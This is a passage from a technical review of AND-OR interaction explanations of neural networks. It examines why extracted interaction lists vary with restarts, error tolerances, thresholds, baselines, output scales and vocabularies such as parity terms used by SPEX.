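Weak effects can lower the overlap even when the runs agree on the strong ones. Suppose that both runs find the same s strong interactions of one type, then fill the remaining places at random from the other groups. The expected number of shared interactions is

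$$s + \frac{(100-s)^2}{1024-s}$$

To match the measured overlaps, s would have to be about 1 for BERT-base's AND lists and 8 for its OR lists. For BERT-large, it would have to be about 10 for the AND lists and 14 for the OR lists. On this reading, the two runs agreed on about 9 strong interactions for BERT-base and about 24 for BERT-large. Those 24 could be a substantial part of a salient list.

The overlap at 100 doesn't show whether the runs agree more on strong interactions than on weak ones or agree equally little at every strength. If they agreed more on the strong ones, a curve of overlap against list length would be high for the top ten interactions and fall as weaker ones entered the lists. Chen and colleagues draw such curves when they compare different networks, but for the restarts they report only the overlap at 100.

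Chen and colleagues show the five strongest interactions extracted from each of two starting points, for BERT-large and a review that likens a film to a "synchronized swimmer wearing a wool wet-suit". All five were AND interactions from one starting point, while the other gave four AND interactions and one OR interaction. The ten effects range from 2.89 to 4.26 in absolute value, and one is negative. Chen and colleagues present this as a case where different starting points lead to different interactions.

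These effects are large, so weak effects cannot fully explain the low overlap. But this is only one sentence, chosen as an illustration, so it does not show how often the strongest interactions change.

Relabelling explains only a little of the disagreement, because with ten variables, switching single-variable effects between AND and OR can affect at most ten of the 100 entries in each list.

### Ties or unfinished runs?

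Because the objective is convex, either the two runs reached different minimisers with the same objective value, or at least one run stopped before reaching a minimum. A tie would mean that the L1 criterion itself does not determine a unique set of interactions. If a run stopped early, running it longer might remove the disagreement. Chen and colleagues say only that the two runs had similar penalties, and the exact values would help to tell these cases apart.

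The random starts make it a serious possibility that the optimiser stopped too early. With ten variables, the starting values of γ alone add about 10,700 to the expected L1 penalty, because the effects of large groups are so big. The penalty's lower bound, |v(N) − v(∅)|, is usually small, since moving from even odds to 99.9 per cent confidence changes the log odds by only 6.9. If an optimiser removed 99 per cent of the starting noise, the rest would still contribute about 107. This remaining noise would differ between the two runs, and some of it could easily reach the top 100.

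The learning rate is another reason for caution. The group's GitHub page, Lab for Interpretability and Theory-Driven Deep Learning, lists a public code repository for the paper. An example command in a mirrored copy of the repository's README, sjtu-xai-lab's *Generalizable interactions*, sets the learning rate to one millionth for the ordinary L1 extraction from one network.

For a masked sample that keeps five of ten variables, γ_T enters 64 effects. One step of plain gradient descent at that rate can therefore change γ_T by at most 0.000064. Moving it by 1, the standard deviation of the starting values, would take at least 15,625 steps. An optimiser with momentum could move it faster. The README does not give the number of steps or mention the restart experiment, which may have used other settings. The runs could have stopped early, but this is unconfirmed.

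### Starting from zero

Li and Zhang usually start with every γ at zero. This removes variation due to the starting point and makes a run repeatable, but it does not guarantee that the resulting list is the only minimiser.

In the two-variable example with outputs 1, 0.8 and 1.5, the penalty is lowest for any OR effect size t from 0.3 to 0.8. Setting γ to zero gives t = 0.15. If gradient descent starts there and takes small steps, it raises t to 0.3, where the penalty stops falling. The resulting list has no AND interaction.

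If t started at 0.6, it would stay there, and the resulting list would include an AND effect of 0.3. If t started above 0.8, it would fall to 0.8, the other end of the range. Starting at zero always produces the first of these lists, although the network's outputs give no reason to prefer it.

Getting the same answer from several starting points doesn't prove that it is the only one either. In this example, the AND-only list corresponds to t = 0 and the OR-only list to t = 0.3. Starting from either list, or from γ = 0, leads to t = 0.3, so someone who tried these three natural starting points might conclude that the answer was unique.

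Random restarts find more of the solutions with the minimum penalty, but they can miss some too. If two runs reach that minimum with different lists, there is more than one minimiser. There may also be more than one when every run returns the same list.

### A check that would settle it

The extraction can be written as a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve to a proven optimum. To handle the absolute values, the program represents each effect as the difference between two non-negative numbers and minimises the sum of all these numbers, subject to the universal matching equations. With ten variables and the duplicates merged, it has 4,072 unknowns and 1,023 equations.

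Its solution gives the true minimum penalty, P*. Comparing P* with the penalties of the two restart runs would show whether either had stopped early. This needs no further runs of the network, because the 1,024 masked outputs are already available.

The next step is Tibshirani's range calculation, which solves two more linear programs for each interaction to find its smallest and largest effects among all exact fits with penalty P*.

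Suppose an analyst has set a threshold for salient interactions. The ranges then sort the disagreements between two runs:

- If an interaction's effect stays beyond the threshold, with the same sign, over its whole range, every minimal list contains it. A run that leaves it out has not finished.
- If the range lies entirely within the threshold, no minimal list counts the interaction as salient. A run that does has not finished.
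- If the range crosses the threshold, some minimal lists include the interaction and others leave it out. A disagreement about it can be a genuine tie.

Checking all 2,036 interactions this way would take 4,072 extra programs per sentence, but most are probably unnecessary. The first program also yields sample weights like those in the uniqueness test of Zhang, Yin and Cheng. Any interaction whose total weight lies strictly between −1 and 1 has zero effect in every minimiser, so its range is already known. An analyst could also check only the interactions named in a study's conclusions.

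It would make sense to repeat the calculation with a slightly higher limit on the penalty, such as 1 per cent above P*, because few people would prefer one explanation over another for a penalty 0.1 per cent lower. The ranges can only widen as the limit rises, so an interaction that stays salient under the higher limit is a safer finding than one that appears only in the exact minimisers.

A limited search found no published range check of this kind, and no replication or later version of the restart experiment. Researchers still use learned splits between AND and OR, as Li and colleagues did in their 2026 study of pruning. The README links to the fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large networks from the original experiment, so others could run the range check on them.

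## How does the treatment of small errors and small effects change the set?

A list of interactions that matches every masked output exactly also fits the accidental details of those outputs. The Shanghai group therefore usually lets the sums differ slightly from each output. After the extraction, it ignores effects below a cut-off. Both choices change which interactions are listed, especially among those that involve many variables.

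### Why the effects of large groups are fragile

Errors in the outputs affect large groups most, for the same reason as random starting values of γ do: the effect of a group of k variables is a signed sum of 2^k terms. Suppose each output contains an independent error with mean 0 and variance σ². The variances of independent errors add up, and the minus signs make no difference because the formula for variance squares them:

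$$\mathrm{Var}\big(I(S)\big) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} \big((-1)^{|S|-|L|}\big)^2 \sigma^2 = 2^{|S|}\sigma^2$$

Chen and colleagues prove this for AND interactions and state the same result for OR interactions. The standard deviation is the square root, 2^(k/2)σ.

| Order | Outputs in the formula | Standard deviation of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.4σ |
| 2 | 4 | 2σ |
| 4 | 16 | 4σ |
| 6 | 64 | 8σ |
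| 8 | 256 | 16σ |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32σ |

Errors far below the cut-off for a salient interaction can therefore produce many salient interactions. If the outputs of a network with ten variables contained only normally distributed errors, and the cut-off were ten times their standard deviation, about 143 of the 1,023 effects in the AND-only list would still exceed it, almost all from groups of five to nine variables. That is more than the 79.1 salient interactions per sample that Zhang and colleagues found for the model with the most.

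A trained network normally gives the same output each time it processes the same masked sample, so "error" here means an irregularity that a slightly different input or baseline value would have changed. These errors may not be independent. An error that is the same on all masked samples cancels out of every non-empty group's effect, and an error that is a sum of separate contributions from each variable changes only the single-variable effects. Masked samples that share most of their variables probably have similar errors, in which case 2^k overstates the problem.

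Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming independent errors in the outputs. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight in place of a single number. The paper covers one common type, in which the weights have independent normal distributions. Its argument has three steps:

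- Random perturbations of the inputs and lower-layer features of an ordinary network can imitate the effect of uncertain weights.
- Under such perturbations, the AND effects of large groups vary more than those of small groups.
- This sensitivity makes the effects of large groups harder to learn.

The evidence for the imitation is experimental. On four combinations of network and dataset, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' last-layer features was between 0.06 and 0.16, compared with between 4.50 and 21.38 for a simple normal distribution used as a baseline. In further experiments, Bayesian networks had weaker high-order interactions than ordinary networks.

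This work links fragility to what a network learns, whereas the variance formula concerns only what an extraction recovers. But Ren and colleagues add that a Bayesian network can still learn a complex interaction, by reducing the uncertainty of its weights, if the task requires it. So a high-order effect in a trained network may be there because the task requires it.

### The learned error term

To deal with small errors, the extraction gives each masked sample its own error term:

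$$v(T) = v_{\text{and}}(T) + v_{\text{or}}(T) + \epsilon_T, \qquad |\epsilon_T| \leq \tau$$

Chen and colleagues optimise the error terms and the split γ together to minimise the L1 penalty. The AND and OR effects then add up to v(T) − ε_T. If an error term exceeds the cap τ, they reset it to τ.

Li and Zhang introduced the error term to shorten the list of interactions, but Chen and colleagues say it removes small noisy signals that AND and OR interactions cannot model. Taken literally, this is wrong, because universal matching lets interactions fit any table of outputs, even pure noise, though fitting noise takes a long list. The extraction therefore has no separate test for noise, and the error term absorbs whatever part of the outputs would take many interactions to describe.

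The cap has changed over time. Li and Zhang suggest 0.05 of |v(N) − v(∅)|, the gap between the network's outputs on the full input and the fully masked input. Chen and colleagues use 0.02 of that gap, as do Li and colleagues in their pruning study. Zhang and colleagues use 0.02 of the average gap over all input samples. The table compares these rules for two inputs from a dataset with an average gap of 5.

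| Rule | Cap for an input with gap 7 | Cap for an input with gap 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 of the input's own gap | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 of the input's own gap | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 of the average gap | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Averaging gives a looser fit to inputs with small gaps. The input with gap 1 gets a cap of 10 per cent of its own gap. But an input's own gap can be a poor measure of how much its outputs vary. If a network outputs 1 when exactly one of two variables is unmasked and 0 otherwise, the gap is zero, so a cap based on that gap is also zero, although the outputs vary by 1.

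A mismatch of 0.14 in log odds barely changes the probability when the network is confident, but it changes a probability of 50 per cent to 53.5 per cent. A mismatch of 0.35 changes it to 58.7 per cent. On a masked sample near the decision boundary, the sum of the effects can therefore favour a different class from the network's even when the mismatch is within the cap.

Chen and colleagues removed the error term and then checked whether the interactions still explained the outputs of BERT-base and BERT-large. They report a good match on all masked samples, but the method guarantees this result. Because the check used all the interactions, the mismatch on each sample equals the size of its error term, which the cap limits to 2 per cent of the gap. The check confirms that the caps worked, but it cannot show that the removed part was noise.

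### An example with a small shortfall

Suppose a network with two variables outputs 0 when both are masked, 1 when only one is unmasked and 1.96 when both are unmasked. Their effects are almost additive, but their joint effect is 0.04 less than 2, the sum of their separate effects. The table lists six ways to describe these outputs.

| Constant | {1} | {2} | AND of {1,2} | OR of {1,2} | Largest mismatch | L1 penalty |
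|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.04 | 0 | 0 | 2.04 |
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 1.96 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 1 | 0 | 1.96 |
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.92 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 1.92 |

(The penalty here leaves out the constant, as it does in the formula that Li and colleagues use.)

The top row is the AND-only list, which represents the shortfall as a pair effect of −0.04. The second row is also exact, but it represents the same shortfall with an OR effect of 0.04 and single-variable effects reduced to 0.96 each.

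With a tolerance of 0.02, the list 0.99x₁ + 0.99x₂ also fits. It is 0.01 too low when one variable is unmasked and 0.02 too high when both are. This list has no pair effect, so a reader would conclude that the two variables do not interact.

However, an optimiser minimising L1 would not stop at this list, because the tolerance also lets it shrink the effects. It can raise the constant to 0.02 and lower the output on the full input to 1.94, which reduces the penalty to 1.92, the lowest value the tolerance allows. The error terms are then 0.02 on the fully masked sample and 0.02 in the opposite direction on the other three. These errors reach the cap because that lowers the penalty, even though the outputs contain no random noise.

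The bottom two rows of the table both have this minimum penalty. One contains only single-variable effects, and the other contains only interactions between the two variables. The tolerance removes the small pair effect but does not determine whether the variables act separately.

A larger tolerance also admits more lists of every kind. Any list that fits exactly or within a small tolerance also fits within a larger one, so raising the tolerance can never reduce the number of lists that fit or make the shortest of them longer. For the outputs in this example, an exact AND-only list must have a pair effect of −0.04. If each output may be off by 0.02, the pair effect can be anything from −0.12 to 0.04, so even its sign is uncertain.

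For a group of k variables, the same calculation gives a range of 2^k τ on either side of the exact AND-only effect. With τ at 2 per cent of the gap, a group of six has a range of 1.28 times the gap in each direction. The outputs alone no longer narrow the choice within this range, though the L1 penalty does.

A tolerance can change the size of an effect without creating ties among the lists with the lowest penalty. For the pure OR with outputs 0, 1, 1 and 1, the minimiser with a tolerance of 0.02 is still a single OR effect, but its size falls from 1 to 0.96 and the constant rises to 0.02.

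### Which effects count as salient

After the extraction, an analyst has to decide which effects are large enough to report. Li and Zhang call effects near zero "noisy concepts" and the others "salient concepts", but they give no number to separate them. Later papers use three kinds of cut-off:

- **A share of the largest effect.** Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 5 per cent of the largest absolute effect that they extract from each network.
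- **A fixed number of effects.** Chen and colleagues use this rule in the restart experiment (100 of each type) and for the review of *The Ring* (50 in total).
- **The error tolerance.** The threshold that Zhang and colleagues use, 2 per cent of the average gap, is also their tolerance for the fit.

These rules can disagree even about a network with a simple formula:

$$f = 4x_1 + 2x_2 + 0.15\,(x_3 \wedge x_4)$$

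List A contains these three effects. Exchanging 2 units of each single-variable effect for an AND and an OR over {1,2} gives list B, which has effects of 2 for {1}, 2 for the AND, 2 for the OR and 0.15 for {3,4}. Both lists are exact and have the minimum penalty of 6.15. Both include the same small effect for {3,4}, but whether a reader sees it depends on the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Is {3,4} reported in list A? | Is {3,4} reported in list B? |
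|---|---|---|
| 5% of the largest effect | No (threshold 0.2) | Yes (threshold 0.1) |
| The three largest effects | Yes | No |
| 2% of the average gap, if the average is 6.15 | Yes (threshold 0.123) | Yes (threshold 0.123) |
| 2% of the average gap, if the average is 10 | No (threshold 0.2) | No (threshold 0.2) |

The exchange involved only variables 1 and 2, but it changed the status of {3,4} under both rules. Under the 5 per cent rule, this happened because the exchange halved the largest effect. Under the top-three rule, it happened because the exchange created another large effect, which took third place. With these rules, an ambiguity about one pair of variables can look like a disagreement about another.

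A threshold based on the average gap avoids this problem because it is the same for every list. But whether an effect is kept then depends on the other inputs in the dataset. Adding inputs with larger gaps would remove {3,4} from both lists, even though this input and the network's outputs on it had not changed.

The threshold ε also affects how sparse a list appears. A list whose absolute effects add up to P can contain at most P/ε effects larger than ε. Zhang and colleagues' theoretical bound on the number of salient interactions depends on ε in a similar way, so halving ε at least doubles the bound. Counts of salient interactions from papers with different thresholds are therefore not directly comparable.

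Dropping small effects after the extraction introduces a mismatch beyond the one from the error terms. Ren and colleagues collect all the dropped effects in a residual that they describe as small, but the sum may not be negligible even if each effect is. For example, fifty positive effects of 0.019 would all fall below a threshold of 0.02, but together they would add 0.95 to the output on the full input.

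In practice the sum of the omitted effects seems to be modest. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the 100 largest effects, their R² of 0.997 implied a typical mismatch of about 5.5 per cent of the outputs' standard deviation (the square root of 0.003). But this measure gives little weight to high-order effects. With ten variables, 512 of the 1,024 masked samples trigger a single-variable effect, while only the full input triggers an AND effect over all ten. Dropping the ten-variable effect changes only one output and hardly affects R², but that is the output for the actual input, which the list is supposed to explain.

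### Noise or real behaviour?

The variance formula gives a good reason to distrust small high-order effects, and experiments offer some support. Li and colleagues removed a modest share of the parameters from two image classifiers. The classifiers lost about 70 per cent of the total strength of their interactions of order four and above, but their accuracy stayed at around 92 per cent. The lost positive and negative effects almost cancelled out, with an offsetting ratio of 0.96 (1 means complete cancellation). Li and colleagues therefore compare these interactions to noise.

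Cancellation is weak evidence for this, however. For the earlier network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two variables is unmasked, the unique L1 list contains an OR effect of 1 and an AND effect of −1. These cancel completely on the full input, so their offsetting ratio is 1, although they describe a regular rule and neither is noise. The ratio measures how little a set of effects contributes to the output on the full input, but effects that cancel there can still determine the outputs on masked samples.

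Accuracy is also a coarse test, because it changes only when a predicted class changes from right to wrong or the reverse. A network can lose a real pattern that affects its confidence and keep the same accuracy. The pruning results make it plausible that most of the high-order strength does not matter for classification, but they do not justify discarding a particular high-order effect on a particular input, especially if the explanation is meant to find rare or unusual behaviour.

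The thresholds above are the same for all orders, even though the variance formula gives higher-order effects a larger variance. If σ is 0.02, an effect of 0.1 is 3.5 standard deviations from zero for a single variable but only 0.16 for a group of ten. A single threshold therefore either keeps many high-order effects that errors could have produced or removes low-order effects that errors probably did not produce.

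A better test would measure the errors directly by making small changes to the input embeddings that should not matter, recomputing the masked outputs each time, and checking how much each effect varies. Holding the AND-OR split fixed would separate the instability of the outputs from the ties in the L1 problem. The test would not need to assume independent errors, because the measured variation would include the effect of any correlations. Even a small high-order effect would be hard to dismiss as noise if it kept its sign and approximate size across these changes.

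Repeating the extraction would take a manageable amount of time for small networks. Chen and colleagues report an average of about 45 seconds per sentence for a joint extraction from BERT-base and BERT-large, so twenty complete extractions would take about 15 minutes per sentence.

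## Which choices made before the extraction change the set?

The lists compared so far all described the same masked outputs. An analyst can also change the list before extraction, by changing those outputs or the kinds of effect the list may contain. Such changes affect even the AND-only list, which has no ties. Two lists that differ for this reason do not necessarily conflict, because each can be exactly right for its own table of outputs.

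### Baseline values

An analyst wants to explain the output of a network that multiplies two numbers, v = x₁x₂, on the input (1, 1). If the analyst replaces each masked variable with the number b, the network outputs b² when both variables are masked, b when one is, and 1 when neither is. The Harsanyi formula then gives b(1 − b) for each variable and (1 − b)² for the pair.

| Baseline | Constant | {1} | {2} | {1,2} |
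|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 1, the output on the full input. With a baseline of 0, the variables have an effect only together. With 0.5, each also has an effect of its own, and with −1 these individual effects are negative. In the bottom row the baseline equals the input, so masking changes nothing and the variables' effects are all zero.

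The baseline can also create or remove ties in a mixed list. With a baseline of 0, the AND effect of 1 is the only L1 minimiser. At 0.5, the three effects in the table have the same L1 penalty as an AND of 0.5 plus an OR of 0.25. At −1, the only minimiser is an AND of 2 with an OR of −2.

Real images raise the same problem. *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that recognises a bird's head from its forehead, eyes and beak together. If the analyst masks the forehead by blurring it, and the blurred version still triggers 40 per cent of the effect, the AND list gives 60 per cent to the full group and 40 per cent to the eyes and beak, as if the network had a separate pattern for those two. Masking with black patches carries a different risk, because several patches may form a black line that the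 network responds to.

Ren and colleagues prove that a function of the form w(x₁ − δ₁)(x₂ − δ₂)…, with one factor for each variable, has a single AND effect if the baselines are the δ values, but can have up to 2^m effects, counting the constant, if m of the baselines are wrong. They therefore define the best baseline values as those that leave the fewest salient interactions.

Counting salient interactions takes too much computation for large inputs, so Ren and colleagues instead adjust the baselines to reduce how much a variable changes the output when few others are unmasked. This serves as a substitute because wrong baselines tend to break one high-order effect into many low-order ones. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* adjusts baselines more cautiously, minimising the L1 penalty while keeping each baseline within about a tenth of a standard deviation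 of its starting point. The starting point is the variable's mean for tables and text, and black for handwritten digits. On 20 samples from a dataset about television news, the adjusted baselines usually gave fewer strong effects than the means did.

*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* calls adjusting the baseline the safest way to shorten the list, because the fit stays exact for every baseline. But changing the baseline also changes the outputs that the list has to fit, so a shorter list may describe outputs that are easier to fit.

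Tests on made-up functions show that Ren and colleagues' method for learning baselines works when a simple description exists. On 100 random functions with known baselines of 0 or 1, it found the correct baseline in at least 98 per cent of cases, whatever the starting values, with any answer within 0.5 of the true value counted as correct. On a second set of functions, the success rate was between 87 and 92 per cent. But the "true" baselines were those that switch off the patterns in the formula, so the tests were built on the assumption that the simplest description is the right one.

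Ren and colleagues acknowledge that people usually cannot determine the true baseline for real images. They instead masked random parts of an image, measured the total size of the effects that remained, subtracted the total for white noise, and divided the result by the total for the original image. A lower ratio means that masking removed more effects and introduced fewer new ones. They tested 20 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

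| Baseline | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values drawn to suit the visible parts | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The zero baseline did much worse than the mean baseline on MNIST and somewhat better on CIFAR-10, so neither is a safe default. The learned baselines had the lowest ratio on both datasets, but the procedure that learns them also favors small effects, so the low ratio is not independent evidence that they represent absence.

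Sparsity cannot be the only criterion for choosing a baseline. For a single input, the sparsest choice is the input itself, which leaves no effects. Sharing one baseline across many inputs or narrowing its permitted range prevents this, but both restrictions come from the analyst's idea of what absence should mean. A learned baseline is therefore a reasonable convention, but it is circular to choose a baseline because it gives a short list of interactions and then cite the short list as evidence about the network. Finding the same interaction across several plausible baselines would be stronger evidence.

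### The scale of the output

An extraction also needs a single number for each masked sample, which Zhang and colleagues say the analyst can specify manually. Multiplying all the outputs by a constant only rescales the effects, but a nonlinear change, such as converting log odds to probabilities, can create or remove interactions.

Suppose a classifier's log odds are −4 when both variables are masked, −2 when only one is masked, and 0 when neither is masked. The table shows these four predictions on three scales.

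| Scale | None | {1} | {2} | {1,2} | Pair effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds | −4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.280 |
| Log of the probability | −4.018 | −2.127 | −2.127 | −0.693 | −0.457 |

The two variables don't interact when the output is measured in log odds. In probabilities, they reinforce each other, and the pair effect is almost three times as large as either variable's own effect (0.101). In log-probabilities, they partly duplicate each other. All three descriptions are correct, so a claim that two words "interact" in a network is incomplete without the output scale.

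The pair effect in probabilities also depends on the classifier's starting log odds. If we add 4 to all the log odds, they become 0, 2, 2 and 4. The pair effect in log odds is still zero, but the pair effect in probabilities is now −0.280, because the second variable can add less to a probability that is already high.

The log odds are a sensible default if we think of a classifier as adding up evidence, but a network may not work that way. Another common choice is the raw score (logit) that a classifier gives each class before converting the scores to probabilities. If a pair of variables raises every class's raw score by 1, the list for one class's score includes a pair effect of 1. That effect doesn't influence the prediction, because the probabilities and the log odds stay the same.

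For generated text, the analyst must also decide how much of the answer to explain. Zhang and colleagues use the log odds of the next token. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the average log-probability per token of the model's original answer. This average covers the whole answer, but if the answer is long, it dilutes an interaction that affects only one decisive word.

### Which variables, and what stays in the background

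An explanation usually covers only part of the input, such as ten words of a film review or ten of 25 image blocks. The remaining words or blocks stay unmasked throughout, as a fixed background.

The background affects AND and OR interactions differently. In "sit down and take it easy", the words "take", "it" and "easy" form an AND interaction. If "easy" is in the background, it is always present, and the list contains an AND interaction between "take" and "it" instead. In the review that calls a film "boring and disappointing", the two words form an OR interaction. If "disappointing" is in the background, this interaction is always active, so masking "boring" has no effect and the interaction becomes part of the constant.

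The supplement to *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* proves the general rule behind the first example. With a fixed background, a group's AND effect equals its own effect in the complete list plus the effects of all the groups formed by adding background variables to it. With 15 image blocks in the background, each reported effect is the sum of 32,768 effects from the complete list. Some of these may cancel, so the chosen blocks may take part in interactions even if their reported effect is small.

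A different choice of ten variables can change the effect of a group of variables that both choices include. Choosing blocks with high activation in an early layer is practical, but the network's decision may not depend on those blocks.

Researchers can instead merge variables so that they cover the whole input. Zhang and colleagues do this in a separate check, combining the 25 blocks into twelve pairs and one single block. The resulting 13 variables require 8,192 network runs. They use them to test whether image classifiers' average confidence rises steadily and smoothly as more of the image appears, as their mathematical explanation of sparsity assumes. But their counts of salient interactions come from the ten selected blocks, so for images the test and the counts concern different variables.

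Merging changes the list in a predictable way. It removes the masked samples that keep only part of a merged group, and it adds together the effects that can no longer be told apart. Suppose a model splits "raining" into the tokens "rain" and "-ing", and the AND list for a sentence contains these effects:

- {rain}: 2
- {rain, cats}: 1
- {rain, -ing, cats}: −1

If the analyst treats "raining" as one variable, its own effect is 2 and its interaction with "cats" is 1 − 1 = 0, so the interaction disappears although the network is the same. Merging can also lower the order of an interaction, so a third-order interaction among tokens may be a second-order interaction among words.

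Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, study how regrouping input variables changes Shapley values, which split each interaction equally among its variables. They point out that there is no widely accepted way to divide an input into variables, and that a word's Shapley value often differs from the sum of its tokens' values. They trace this difference to interactions that contain some but not all of the word's tokens.

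That explanation fits the new measure that Zheng and colleagues propose, but it is incomplete for ordinary Shapley values. Suppose an AND interaction among the five tokens "rain", "-ing", "cats", "and" and "dogs" has a value of 1. Each token receives 1/5, so the two parts of "raining" together receive 2/5. If "raining" is one variable, the interaction has only four members and the word receives 1/4. The two results conflict even though the interaction contains the whole word. The new measure avoids this by giving the word 2/5.

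Some studies use parts that people have marked by hand. Zhang and colleagues, for example, divide faces into nine parts, such as the nose and the mouth. The resulting lists of interactions are easy to read, partly because they can contain only combinations of the parts the annotator chose.

### Other vocabularies

A list can use building blocks other than AND and OR. Exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two variables is unmasked, needs three AND effects: 1 for each variable and −2 for the pair. If OR effects are also available, it needs only two, an OR effect of 1 and an AND effect of −1.

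Another vocabulary uses parity. A parity term for a group of variables is +1 when an even number of them are unmasked and −1 when an odd number are. Exclusive-or needs only one parity term besides a constant:

$$x_1 \oplus x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}(-1)^{x_1+x_2}$$

But a two-variable AND, which is a single effect in the Harsanyi list, needs three parity terms besides a constant:

$$x_1 \wedge x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{1}{4}(-1)^{x_1} - \tfrac{1}{4}(-1)^{x_2} + \tfrac{1}{4}(-1)^{x_1+x_2}$$

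The table shows how many terms each vocabulary needs, leaving out constants.

| Function of two variables | AND only | AND and OR | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OR | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Exclusive-or | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The gap widens with larger groups. Besides a constant, an AND over ten variables needs 1,023 parity terms, and a parity term over ten variables needs 1,023 AND effects. The baseline also matters. The multiplication network from the start of this section is exactly one AND effect with a baseline of 0, but with a baseline of −1 it outputs 1, −1, −1 and 1, which is exactly one parity term.

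Any table of outputs has exactly one parity list and exactly one AND-only list, so uniqueness is no reason to prefer one vocabulary over the other. Zhang and colleagues accept that AND and OR interactions are not the only possible representation, and describe their method as projecting the network's patterns onto the space of these interactions.

### Methods that assume a short list

Researchers outside the Shanghai group have used sparsity to explain inputs with far more than ten variables. If only a few terms matter, a method can look for them without running the network on all 2^n masked samples.

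*Learning to Understand* (Kang, 2024) assumes a short AND list. The Möbius transform calculates this list, whose coefficients are the Harsanyi dividends. If the list has K non-zero effects, the number of masked samples the algorithm needs grows in proportion to K × n, under certain assumptions. If no interaction has more than t variables, the algorithm can use group testing, which finds a few positive items by testing many at once in pools. The number of samples then grows in proportion to K × t × log n. In several examples, the resulting lists were up to twice as faithful to the original function as Shapley values and similar scores with the same number of terms.

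Kang and colleagues report in *SPEX* that this approach fails in practice because the AND vocabulary amplifies noise, which is also why large groups are fragile. A ten-variable AND effect adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so independent errors with standard deviation σ give it a standard deviation of 32σ. A parity coefficient averages the same outputs with varying signs, so its standard deviation is σ/32.

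SPEX therefore looks for a short list of parity terms, using what mathematicians call the Fourier transform for on-off variables. It works in three steps:

- It selects masks in a pattern that adds the parity coefficients together in groups. If the list is short, many groups contain only one large coefficient.
- It repeats the pattern with some of the masks switched. The resulting changes of sign reveal which variables belong to the large coefficient, and an error-correcting code from telecommunications helps to read them despite noise.
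- It removes the terms it has found, which makes others easier to identify, and repeats the search.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, using words as the variables, and on two sets of questions about longer texts, using words or sentences. For each input, they compared SPEX's predictions with the model's outputs on 10,000 random masks. On long inputs, SPEX reconstructed the outputs up to about 20 per cent more faithfully than methods that score each variable separately. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

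Zhang and colleagues measured R² on the same outputs from which they had extracted the effects, so testing on random masks is a better check. But if each of 1,000 variables is kept with probability one half, nearly all masks will keep between 450 and 550 of them. The score therefore mostly measures the fit on half-masked inputs, which may be a poor guide to the fit on the complete text.

*ProxySPEX* (2025) reduces the number of model runs by also using the fact that important interactions in language models are often hierarchical. When a large group has a strong effect, its smaller subgroups tend to have one too. The method first fits gradient-boosted trees (a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) to the masked outputs, then extracts interactions from the trees. It improves on separate scores by 20 per cent with a tenth of the model runs that SPEX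 needs.

This hierarchy could partly come from the vocabulary. A single AND over three variables has a parity term for each variable, each pair, and the full group. A network that used isolated AND patterns would therefore look hierarchical when described in parity terms.

SPEX can also convert its parity list into AND effects. The conversion multiplies each parity term's contribution to a k-variable AND effect by 2^k, so an error of 0.01 in one parity coefficient becomes an error of 0.32 in a five-variable AND effect. The converted list may also be long, because one parity term over five variables produces 31 AND effects.

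Both vocabularies may succeed because a network with mostly low-order interactions can have a fairly short list in either one. For example, 20 AND interactions between different pairs of ten variables can be rewritten using at most 20 parity terms for pairs, ten for single variables, and a constant.

Kang and colleagues cite the Shanghai group's work on sparse AND interactions to support their assumption about parity. A short list of one type of interaction is therefore weak evidence that the network computes with that type.

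### Shapley-type indices

Shapley-type indices summarise the effects in a list. They are useful for ranking variables or pairs, but most do not add up to the network's output on every masked sample.

The Shapley value has one number per variable. Li and Zhang give formulas for two extensions to groups:

- The Shapley interaction index of a group T adds up the AND effects of T and of every larger group that contains it. It divides the effect of a group with s extra variables by s + 1.
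- The Shapley-Taylor index has a maximum order k. Groups smaller than k keep their AND effects. Groups of exactly k variables also receive shares of the effects of larger groups that contain them, and groups above k receive zero.

The example network has a single AND effect of 1 over three variables. For each masked sample, the last two columns show the sum of the values it would trigger if we read them as AND effects.

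| Measure | Each variable | Each pair | All three | Sum with all unmasked | Sum with only {1,2} unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND effects | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | – | – | 1 | 2/3 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.17 |
| Shapley-Taylor index, k = 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

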